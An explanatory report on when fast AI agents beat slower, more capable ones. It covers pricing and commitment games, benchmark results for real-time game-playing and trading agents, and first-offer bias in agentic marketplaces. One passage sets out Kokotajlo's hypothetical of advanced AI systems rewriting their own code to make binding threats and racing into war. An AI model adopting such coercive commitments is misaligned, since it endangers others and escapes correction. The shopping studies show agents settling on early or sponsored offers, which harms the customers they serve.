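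This is the closest formal case of speed giving one party power over another's choices. Firm 1 can charge any price, but firm 2 has determined in advance how much firm 1 will earn at each price. This power is limited, because firm 1 ends up no worse off than when both firms set prices simultaneously. Buyers bear the loss, and since the two firms never agree on anything, there is no cartel for a competition authority to find.

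It is unknown whether any real firm does this. Many firms do leave a pricing rule in place for long periods, and pricing software providers advertise both fast reactions and rules that need no attention. Brown and MacKay leave it to future research to determine how much the rules firms actually use raise prices in this way.

The model also does not explain why the slow firm stays slow. On an online marketplace, the platform can keep a seller slow, because it controls how often sellers may change their prices and which software they may use. Brown and MacKay calculate that a platform which sells its own products there would give itself the fastest pricing and full commitment, unless it placed substantial weight on consumers' interests. The platform's lead would then come from its control of the rules, and a rival could not catch up by buying better software.

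### When a quick response is a weakness

The game of Chicken shows the opposite effect. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. When neither can see what the other will do, each goes straight half the time in the symmetric equilibrium and gets 1.5 on average.

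Now suppose the second driver always sees the first one's choice in time and responds as well as possible. The first driver locks the steering wheel and goes straight. The second driver gets 1 if it swerves and 0 if it doesn't, so it swerves. Its quick reactions have reduced its average result from 1.5 to 1, while the first driver gets 3. The first driver doesn't need to be quick, as long as it cannot change course and the second driver knows this.

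The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can become stronger by giving up options, for example by making a public promise that would be damaging to break, because the other side then has to choose between accepting and getting nothing. In one of his examples, two parachutists have landed apart and need to meet. One announces by radio that he will wait where he is and that his receiver is broken. The other has to do all the walking, because no reply can change the first one's mind.

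According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the same division of roles appears in machine learning when one part of a learning system changes slowly and another adapts quickly. The slow part corresponds to the leader in a game and the fast part to the follower. The paper describes freezing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as equivalent to making a credible commitment. An operator could therefore gain from deploying an agent that rivals know cannot learn from their threats.

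If committing first is so valuable, agents may race to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could go wrong among agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

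In this argument, "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits before learning of its rival's commitment cannot be swayed by it, even if the rival committed a day earlier. Low latency may then be no help, since an agent that quickly gathers information about its rivals also learns sooner about commitments it will want to yield to.

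The danger is that agents commit before they have thought enough and their commitments turn out to be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullying. They use different standard formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

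One objection is that a capable system would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early takes effect before the system has had time to learn to choose commitments wisely. Another objection is that people rarely make or carry out devastating threats. He answers that software can make commitments that people cannot, by changing its own code, and that others may find those commitments easier to believe. He is not certain that the problem is large. No experiment supports the argument, and it applies best to agents that can prove to each other what their code will do.

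There is no agreed solution to commitment races either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally proposed that an agent could resist pressure by committing itself before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

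### Fast traders in the laboratory

An agent can also lose by using its speed to make concessions. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) had 746 students at Wuhan University trade with each other or with simple trading programs. Each session had eight trading periods of two and a half minutes, during which buyers and sellers could post or accept offers at any time. Each market had six buyers and either one, two or six sellers.

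The agents used a 1997 algorithm that adjusts their profit margins based on which offers succeed. Fast agents could submit or revise an offer about once a second, and slow agents about once every five seconds. In most sessions, one side of the market was all people, and the other was all people, all slow agents or all fast agents. The table shows how much of the surplus, the total possible gain from trade, each kind of trader captured.

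| Role, always against human traders | People | Slow agents | Fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| Six buyers facing two sellers | 37% | 41% | 5% |
| Six buyers facing one seller | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| Six sellers facing six buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Two sellers facing six buyers | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One seller facing six buyers | 76% | 86% | 33% |

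Fast agents did far worse than people or slow agents in every comparison. When six fast buyers faced a single human seller, the seller took 97 percent of the surplus, which is close to charging each buyer the most it would pay. A fast agent that was the only seller kept just a third of the surplus, even though being the only seller should have given it the stronger bargaining position.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the fast agents' offers piled up on their own side of the market. When many offers to buy were waiting and few to sell, buyers faced higher prices. A person on the other side could get a better offer by waiting a second or two.

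Speed did help buyers in one setting, where three people and three fast agents traded on each side. The fast buyers captured 30 percent of the surplus and the human buyers 25 percent. Fast sellers in the same markets still did worse than human sellers, capturing 20 percent compared with 24 percent.

The fast agents in the experiment also adjusted their margins after rejected offers, while the slow ones ignored rejections, so part of the difference may come from how the agents learned rather than from their speed. Peng and colleagues also ran simulations in which programs replaced the people and the market conditions varied. Slow agents again did better in most cases. In one exception, a slow agent that was the only seller got higher prices than a fast one in the same position but sold too few units before time ran out. It captured 82 percent of the surplus, while the fast one captured 85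 percent.

A fast agent can still concede slowly. If its operator had programmed it to hold its price for five seconds, it could have conceded as slowly as the slow agent while still accepting a good offer at once. The speed trap affects agents that act whenever they can, and the algorithm in this experiment could not detect that waiting would be more profitable.

### What decides whether speed helps

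The same two firms can gain or lose from a quick response depending on what they choose. Suppose the firms from the pricing example have to decide how much to produce, and prices then adjust until everything is sold. The same demand equations give

p1 = 10 − (2/3)q1 − (1/3)q2

and similarly for firm 2. If both choose at once, each produces 6 units and earns 24.0. If firm 1 chooses first and firm 2 always responds, firm 1 produces 6.43 units because it knows that firm 2 will cut back. Firm 2 produces 5.89 and earns only 23.2, while firm 1 earns 24.1. The ability to respond was worth 0.8 to firm 2 when the firms chose prices, and costs it 0.8 when they choose quantities.

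An agent that reacts faster gains when its rival, expecting a response, does best by opening with a move that helps the faster agent. It loses when the rival's best opening move leaves it to choose between yielding and a worse outcome. In the pricing game, the rival (firm 1) raises its price, which sends customers to firm 2. In the quantity game, the rival produces a large quantity, and in Chicken it goes straight.

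Reacting faster can also make an agent's rivals react faster. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study two firms whose pricing algorithms learn to charge a low price instead of a high one. Each firm chooses only how fast its algorithm learns. Both always end up at the low price, so the firms compete over what they earn before they get there. In their example, a firm gains 1 by undercutting a rival that charges the high price, but 2 by matching a rival that charges the low one. A firm that learns faster therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to cut its price, and the profitable period ends sooner. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, the best rate is about 0.91. If undercutting a high price were worth at least as much as matching a low one, the firm would always do better to learn faster.

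Committing early enough can turn a bad position into a good one. In the game of Chicken, the first driver cannot be exploited if they are known to go straight whenever the second driver locks the steering wheel, because locking it would then cause a crash. But the first driver has to be bound to this response before the second one acts. Otherwise the first driver would swerve, since a crash is the worst outcome for both.

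Finally, the rival's move has to last long enough for the response to matter, as a locked steering wheel or a price fixed for a week does. If firm 1 could revise its price as quickly as firm 2 could respond, firm 2 would lose its advantage and both would charge 3.33.

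## When does a fast AI agent beat a more capable slow one?

The firms in the pricing example always chose the most profitable price available, so they differed only in their speed and their commitments. Language-model agents also differ in how well they decide. A larger model, or one that writes out more reasoning steps, usually decides better but takes longer, and the situation may have changed by the time its action takes effect.

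### How long is it worth thinking?

Kang and colleagues write the total reward in a static task as

r = Σ R(a | c)

and in a changing environment as

r = Σ R(a | E(t + Δ))

In these formulas, a is an action, c is the information the agent had when inference began, t is the time of its observation, Δ is the inference time, and E(t + Δ) is the state of the environment when inference ends. R is the reward for one action, and Σ sums the rewards for all actions. Longer inference can only help under the first formula, but under the second it may lose more reward than it gains.

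Suppose a fast agent takes half a second and chooses correctly 60 percent of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. Events that make the choice worthless arrive at random, on average λ times per second. If q is the chance of choosing correctly, the chance of success is

q × e^(−λΔ)

If such an event arrives once a minute on average, the slow agent succeeds 83 percent of the time and the fast one 60 percent. If one arrives every five seconds, the slow agent succeeds 33 percent of the time and the fast one 54 percent. The two do equally well when events arrive about every 11 seconds.

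The fast agent can also make ten decisions while the slow one makes one. That helps if each decision can earn something and mistakes cost little. If mistakes are expensive, an agent with poor judgement may just lose money sooner.

### Trading and fighting with models of different sizes

Kang and colleagues compared models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They also sped up each model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which makes its answers worse if taken too far.

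In the first test, HFTBench, each agent starts with $10,000 and trades on past price data. Whenever the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds 2 percent, the agent must decide whether to trade.

| Model | Precision | Latency | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, a fifth of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | +26.5% |
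| 14 billion | 8 bits, two fifths of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits, a tenth of layers at 4 bits | 386 ms | −7.3% |

Compressing a model from 16 bits to 8 barely affects the quality of its answers, so the larger model's rise from 17.2 to 23.1 percent probably comes from speed. Further compression helped until the answers got worse. The smaller model was faster than the larger one in every version but always lost money.

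The simulator ranks the agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices, so it cannot show how much speed is worth on a real exchange. But this makes the smaller model's losses more convincing, since it lost money despite the better prices. The finer differences in the results are less reliable, because the test covers only two shares, Nvidia and Amazon, on one day in August 2024, and because Kang and colleagues picked the mixture of 8 and 4 bits that had performed best for each model.

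The second test used the video game Street Fighter, where a bad move does much less harm than a bad trade and there is less strategy to work out. A model with 3 billion parameters and a latency of 195 milliseconds earned the highest rating. It finished ahead of slower models with 7 billion parameters, which took 354 milliseconds or more, and a faster model with 1.5 billion, which took 142 milliseconds.

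The 3-billion model also played against a slower version of itself, which comes close to isolating the effect of speed. The 8-bit version took 222 milliseconds and won 72.5 percent of its matches against the 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds. Further compression raised the win rate to 80 percent at 200 milliseconds, but it fell to 12.5 percent at 178 and zero at 153. At those two speeds, compression had ruined the model's play, and the extra speed was useless because the game accepts only about five actions per second.

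### Games that keep running

The difference in latency is much larger in RealtimeBench, the set of video-game tests by Pan and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, meaning it picks from a list of permitted actions instead of writing text.

GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused during inference. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 to Jev's 13.51, on a scale where 100 means reaching a set target. In Snake, the snake moves about 28 times while GPT-6.1 Sol makes one decision. GPT-6.1 Sol's score works out to one piece of food in ten games, compared with about 13 pieces per game for Jev.

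Among models fast enough to keep up with the game, however, the quality of their decisions still matters. All ten decision models in the benchmark responded in less than a second, yet their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest, at 0.25 seconds, scored 7.42. The highest score went to StartLux 27B, which was one of the slowest of the ten at 0.82 seconds.

Models differ in many ways besides latency, so it helps to keep the model the same and change the speed of the game. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) did this with 100 small games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played them at low and extra-high reasoning effort.

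| Speed of the game | Games solved, low effort | Games solved, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused during inference | 58% | 75% |

The additional reasoning made almost no difference at normal speed, but it added 15 percentage points when the game ran 64 times slower and 17 when the game paused. The games are playable at normal speed, since one of the researchers solved 9 of a random sample of 20 on the first attempt. An operator that pays for more reasoning therefore benefits only when the contest leaves enough time for it.

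### Thinking before the contest

A slow model can do its thinking in advance. For example, Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the teacher for Jev, in a method they call TORSI.

1. Jev plays a set of practice games at normal speed.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol studies Jev's failures, returns to saved positions in paused or slowed games, and tries other actions.
3. It drafts written instructions, for instance that Mario must release the jump button before jumping again.
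4. Jev tries the draft at normal speed, and GPT-6.1 Sol revises it.
5. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a second set of games.

The final scores come from a third set of games not used in the teaching. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Jev acts alone during play, so the teacher's response time of 19 seconds doesn't slow it down.

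The practice seems to be essential. After one round, instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote only from watching Jev's failures left the score at 13.08. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The amount of practice also differed between these versions, so the comparison isn't exact. A greater limitation is that the teacher needs situations it can pause and replay, which isn't possible with a real auction.

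The same instructions raised the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05, slightly above Jev's. A rival that obtained them could therefore gain as much as the operator that paid for the teaching. Such a lead would last only as long as the instructions stayed secret or kept improving.

A more capable model can become faster by writing better programs to act for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, it prepared for the moving keyboard by writing its own script, which finds each key in a screenshot and clicks it within 200 milliseconds. Across the 100 games, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. The rate for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, rose only from 1 to 5 percent.

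An operator with access to both a fast model and a slower one may not have to choose between them. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes an agent for simulated disasters in which a fast component acts immediately while a slower one checks and corrects its choices. The combination scored 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the fast component alone.

### Slow agents against live opponents

An opponent can take advantage of an agent's delay, but the opponent may also be slow. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models command small armies against each other on a map. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model that reasons at length, won every match when the two sides took turns, but 21 percent of matches when both could act at any time.

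The most useful comparison is between two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the agents took turns, the version that reasons at length won 50 percent of its matches and the version that answers directly won 23 percent. In real time, the reasoning version won 42 percent and the direct version won 73 percent. The reasoning version took 95 actions per game and the direct version took 492. Li and colleagues also found that a capable model could remain strong if it ran on fast servers, which they say is why GLM-4.6 came first in real time, with 75 percent.

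*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result with a shooting game. In the game's competitive level, four different models each control one character, and the last survivor wins. Three quarters of a model's score depends on how many opponents it defeats and one quarter on how long it survives. In the turn-based version, the game waits for all four models before each step. In real time, it advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a character stands still whenever its model has no new action ready.

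| Model | Median latency | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Playing in real time narrowed the score gap between the slowest model, Gemini-3.1 Pro, and the fastest, Gemma-4 E4B, from 0.75 to 0.43. Gemini still came first, even though its character stood still for about 80 of every 81 steps in the 40-millisecond version. Gemma's recorded shooting accuracy was zero throughout, so its higher score must come from surviving for more of the match, rather than fighting better, against opponents that real-time play had weakened.

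### Why the benchmarks disagree

In RealtimeBench, the slow model had to keep up with the game itself and faced a fast model that could play reasonably well. In ROAR's competitive level, Gemini's opponents were either also slow or too weak to exploit its delays. Wang and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, so Gemini took 3 seconds where GPT-6.1 Sol took 19. A character that stands still for 3 seconds may be unharmed, while Mario keeps running towards the enemy.

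ROAR also has levels without rival models, and the results there resemble those in RealtimeBench. In these levels, one character, or a team of four controlled by the same model, collects coins while automatic gun turrets shoot at them. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple bot that follows fixed rules and a version of Qwen-3.5 27B that they slowed by 3 seconds.

| Agent | Latency | Team, turn-based | Team, 250 ms steps | Alone, turn-based | Alone, 250 ms steps |
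|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B, slowed down | 3.2 s | – | 0.02 | – | 0.14 |
| Rule-based bot | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Qwen scored far lower than Gemini in turn-based play but overtook it in real time. With the same latency as Gemini, Qwen fell behind again, so its real-time lead came from speed. The bot, which needs almost no time to decide, did better than both. In the fighting levels, where Qwen faced these bots, a 3-second delay cut its average from 0.63 opponents defeated per match to zero.

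Gemini did not face the bot or the larger Qwen model in the competitive level, so its win there does not show that it could beat a fast and competent opponent.

A slow model can also do well under time pressure if the task changes slowly enough and is hard to understand. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, tested agents on 20 games and 30 simulated web tasks, such as winning a live auction or reserving a cinema seat before somebody else takes it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts for 36 percent of the tasks, while Jev, which responded in less than a second, did so for 8 percent. Jev may also have had little chance to use its speed, because the benchmark supplied a new screenshot only once a second.

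Tang and colleagues gave the same tasks to 27 human volunteers. In the games, the volunteers acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The volunteers succeeded in 72 percent of their attempts and the best agent in 32 percent. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and the volunteers only 7 percent, probably because the volunteers needed longer to understand the instructions. An agent that takes longer between actions can therefore still finish a task sooner if it reads and understands the instructions faster.

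Delay still hurt performance on these tasks. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of them when the clock stopped during inference and 14 percent when it kept running.

### One model directing many agents

An operator with several agents can let each decide for itself or have one model direct them all. Central direction should improve coordination, but the central model has more to read and write. Wang and colleagues compared both arrangements in ROAR's team level. In the decentralized version, a separate copy of the model controls each of the four characters, sees only what that character sees and cannot communicate with the other copies. In the centralized version, one model receives all four views and chooses all four actions.

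Central control improved the score when the game waited. It also raised median latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds for Gemini and from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds for Qwen-3.5 9B. Most of the benefit disappeared when the game ran in 250-millisecond steps. With 40-millisecond steps, central control helped little or not at all, and sometimes did worse than separate control.

Memory and multi-round reasoning can also improve an agent's decisions, but they slow it down. When Wang and colleagues added both, Gemini's latency rose to 5.9 seconds. The additions helped Gemini slightly with 250-millisecond steps and hurt it with 40-millisecond ones. A faster model has more time for extra reasoning. Qwen-3.5 9B still responded in 0.19 seconds with the same additions, and its score with 250-millisecond steps rose from 0.00 to 0.05.

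Training in advance avoids the problem, much as the written instructions did for Jev. After Gemma-4 E4B trained on the single-character level, its score there rose from 0.00 to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps, and its latency barely changed.

The comparison of central and separate control covers only two models and four characters, so it does not establish a general limit on central control. But a central model that chooses every action has more to process with each agent it directs. If each further character delayed Gemini by about 0.56 seconds, as the first three extra ones did, it would need about a minute to choose one action for each of a hundred characters. That delay would be acceptable for planning a week's deliveries but too long for a fight.

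When situations change within seconds, an operator with many agents has good reason to let each one choose its own actions. The operator can still control them by setting their goals and instructions beforehand and revising both between contests. Latency limits how closely an operator can direct its agents in the moment without limiting how many it can own.

### Do the quickest agents lead a group?

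When agents must decide together, a fast one may gain influence by speaking first and more often. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recorded how fast agents responded in a game designed to study deception. Four different models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which gives 2 points to an agent alone in the room or 1 point each to two agents who share it. An agent that chooses the fourth room loses a point, and only one agent knows which room that is. The agents have 35 seconds to exchange messages, then another 35 in which they can also vote for a room.

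The fastest of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Terra, took 2.4 seconds per turn and had a median of 13 turns per game. The slowest, Grok 4.6, took 8.7 seconds and had a median of 4 turns. The slower models' proposals also arrived after the faster models' proposals.

Speed had little effect on who did well. Among agents that did not know the secret, the fastest model entered the bad room in 33 percent of games and the slowest in 39 percent, but the second fastest did so in only 25 percent. Agents that knew the secret had a food room to themselves in 86 to 100 percent of games, with no pattern by speed.

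How much the models led varied for reasons other than speed. Casey and colleagues classified GPT-5.6 Terra as driving the discussion in 80 percent of games when it had the secret and 21 percent when it did not. Claude Opus 5 ranked among the most assertive models by the messages it wrote, but near the middle by the messages the others received. The game cut off long messages, and some messages arrived after the discussion had moved on.

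The design may have understated the disadvantage of being slow. Voting stayed open for 45 seconds after the announced deadline so that slow models could still take part, though the agents didn't know this. The study also compares different models, which vary in much more than latency. Slowing down a single model, as Wang and colleagues did with Qwen, would better isolate the effect of speed.

The rule for ending a discussion could matter more than any agent's speed. According to *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), current systems often run for a fixed number of rounds, and the slowest agent determines how long the group takes. A fast agent cannot settle anything early under such a rule. But if three votes out of five are enough, the three fastest agents can decide before the other two answer. This saves time, but the group may commit to an agreement that it would have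 rejected after further reasoning.

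## Do AI agents that buy things favour the seller who answers first?

First-proposal bias is a buying agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives without comparing later ones. A customer who asks three restaurants for offers can wait a minute for the slower ones and compare all three. If the customer's agent accepts the first offer anyway, it gives the fastest restaurant an advantage that the market's rules, unlike a stock exchange's, do not require. The main evidence for this bias comes from a simulated market built at Microsoft.

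### A market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents represent customers and businesses. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a home-improvement contractor. A purchase took four steps.

1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for instance to ask about prices or parking.
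3. A business's agent replies and can send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worthless. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and V is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $12 gains $8 if the purchase meets every requirement, but loses $12 if the restaurant lacks the parking they requested. The time spent waiting does not affect the result.

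The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller models with downloadable weights. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

### How often did the first offer win?

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of a business's position in the search results separately from the effect of the order in which proposals arrived. For the search test, they listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, one of the small models, chose the last business 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

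The order of proposals mattered far more. Across all models that completed purchases, the first proposal won 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never did. Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* gives one set of results by model.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
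| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. In the last three rows, the first proposal won 12 to 14 times as often as the third. But GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third's (60 percent versus 13.3 percent).

The larger ratios are also imprecise. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, as are the two for GPT-4.1, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases. If so, Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 14 times and the third once. Choosing the first 13 times and the third twice would have cut its ratio from 14 to 6.5, and 15 purchases could not produce a ratio of 30. The evidence for the bias itself is much stronger. A buyer choosing at random among three proposals would pick the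 first at least 12 times in only about 3 of every 10,000 tests of 15 purchases.

The results also show only the order in which proposals arrived, not the time between them. They therefore do not show whether a buyer would have waited for an offer that arrived one second later, or how much a seller would gain by halving its latency.

### Does taking the first offer cost the buyer anything?

A buyer loses nothing by taking the first offer if all the offers are the same. *BEACON* (2025) sets out the classical rule for when to stop searching, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. A buyer should stop once the expected gain from one more offer is no greater than the cost of getting it.

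Suppose restaurants charge between $10 and $20 for the same meal, with every price in that range equally likely. If the best offer so far is p dollars, the chance that the next one is cheaper is (p − 10)/10, and a cheaper one saves (p − 10)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore

(p − 10)²/20

A buyer with an offer of $15 can expect to save $1.25 by waiting for another offer. If waiting for each further offer costs 5 cents, the buyer should accept any price up to $11 and otherwise wait. A buyer who always takes the first offer pays $15 on average, while one who waits for three offers and takes the cheapest pays $12.50.

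Bansal and colleagues describe the three businesses in the search test as identical, but they do not describe the competing offers in the proposal test. They conclude that even better offers lose if they arrive late. If the offers in the proposal test were also identical, no late offer was better, so they inferred this conclusion without testing it directly.

Microsoft's main experiments, in which prices differed, give mixed evidence. In one version, each customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses without having to search. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4.5 came close to the best possible result in this version and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that always took the first suitable offer would do no better than that random choice, unless the cheapest businesses also tended to reply first. Sonnet 4.5 may have compared prices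 in its messages before any formal proposal arrived.

When searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted early proposals from them. But Microsoft notes that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, which would lower the gain even if the agent compared every offer carefully.

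### What do newer models do when a better option comes later?

No published study appears to repeat the proposal test with 2026 models or to measure how much response speed matters when agents shop with real money. Several 2026 studies vary the order in which an agent sees its options. This tests whether the agent stops looking too early, but not whether it will wait for slower sellers to answer.

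The order of options has a large effect on which one agents choose when the options are otherwise the same. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave agents pairs of software tools with identical descriptions. The first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, although Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how marketing affects shopping agents, also found a strong bias towards the first option.

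The effect is weaker when the options differ. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between two or three hotels, using profiles of 179 real hotels in New York, and presented each choice in two orders. Five small models took the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, regardless of what it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, and the more capable ones weighed price and quality more consistently, but one of the 23 still chose the hotel listed earlier about 81 percent of the time. The models saw all the hotels at once, so they could compare them without waiting.

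*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a better offer arrives late. It used nine simulated shopping sites with exactly one best product for each task. In one test, an inferior product was moved into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at this product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

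Li and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on high reasoning effort, on a shopping site with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. On a neutral version of the site, it bought the best product 90 percent of the time. When the site promoted other products and buried the best one, it failed in all 50 attempts and never looked past the first page. A procedure that made the agent settle the customer's aims before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success rate from zero to 80 percent.

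A strong 2026 model can still stop early and leave the customer significantly worse off, but its operator may be able to correct much of this without a new model. The same procedure brought a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to only 4 percent. Looking at another page also takes an agent some effort, whereas waiting for a proposal takes none, so agents may behave differently in the two tests.

Agents that sell can make a similar mistake. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a seller's agent negotiate with several buyers using a limited number of messages. Standard models concentrated on the highest early bid instead of finding out which buyer could pay most. The seller had every opening bid before it replied, so arriving early gave no buyer an advantage. Training the agent on the profit it earned made it explore more and close more deals with high-value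 buyers.

An agent that makes the first offer can also affect the price without winning the sale. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents posted offers to buy and sell that everyone could see. Rivals improved on the standing offer by the smallest amount allowed, so the first agent could easily lose the trade. But its price still influenced the other side of the market, whose opening offers stayed close to it even though nothing forced them to.

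### A market in which speed gave no advantage

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that agents can get very different results even when none can benefit from replying quickly. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then negotiated in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. A program called on them in random order, so writing a reply faster did not let an agent post it sooner.

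Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the Opus-only runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and for $38, to the same buyer, when Haiku was. The price estimates may overstate the effect of bargaining skill, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities.

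Some agents did not settle for the first acceptable price. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in another, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

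Smaller models usually reply faster, so Haiku might have done better in a market that rewarded the first reply, but Project Deal did not test this. Its participants were also colleagues trading household items, with little reason to exploit one another's agents.

### When would the bias concentrate sales?

Suppose ten businesses sell the same thing and each customer's agent contacts three of them at random. If the businesses always reply in the same order of speed and the agent always takes the first offer, the fastest business wins whenever an agent contacts it, which is 30 percent of the time. The second fastest wins only when an agent contacts it but not the fastest, which happens 23 percent of the time. The table compares this case with three others. The row for GPT-4.1 uses the model's selection rates of 60 percent for the first proposal and 13.3 percent for the third, and assigns the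 remaining 26.7 percent to the second.

| Response times | Businesses contacted | Agent's choice | Fastest business's share | Top three's share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | All ten | First offer | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Fixed ranking | Three | First offer | 30% | 71% | 2,008 |
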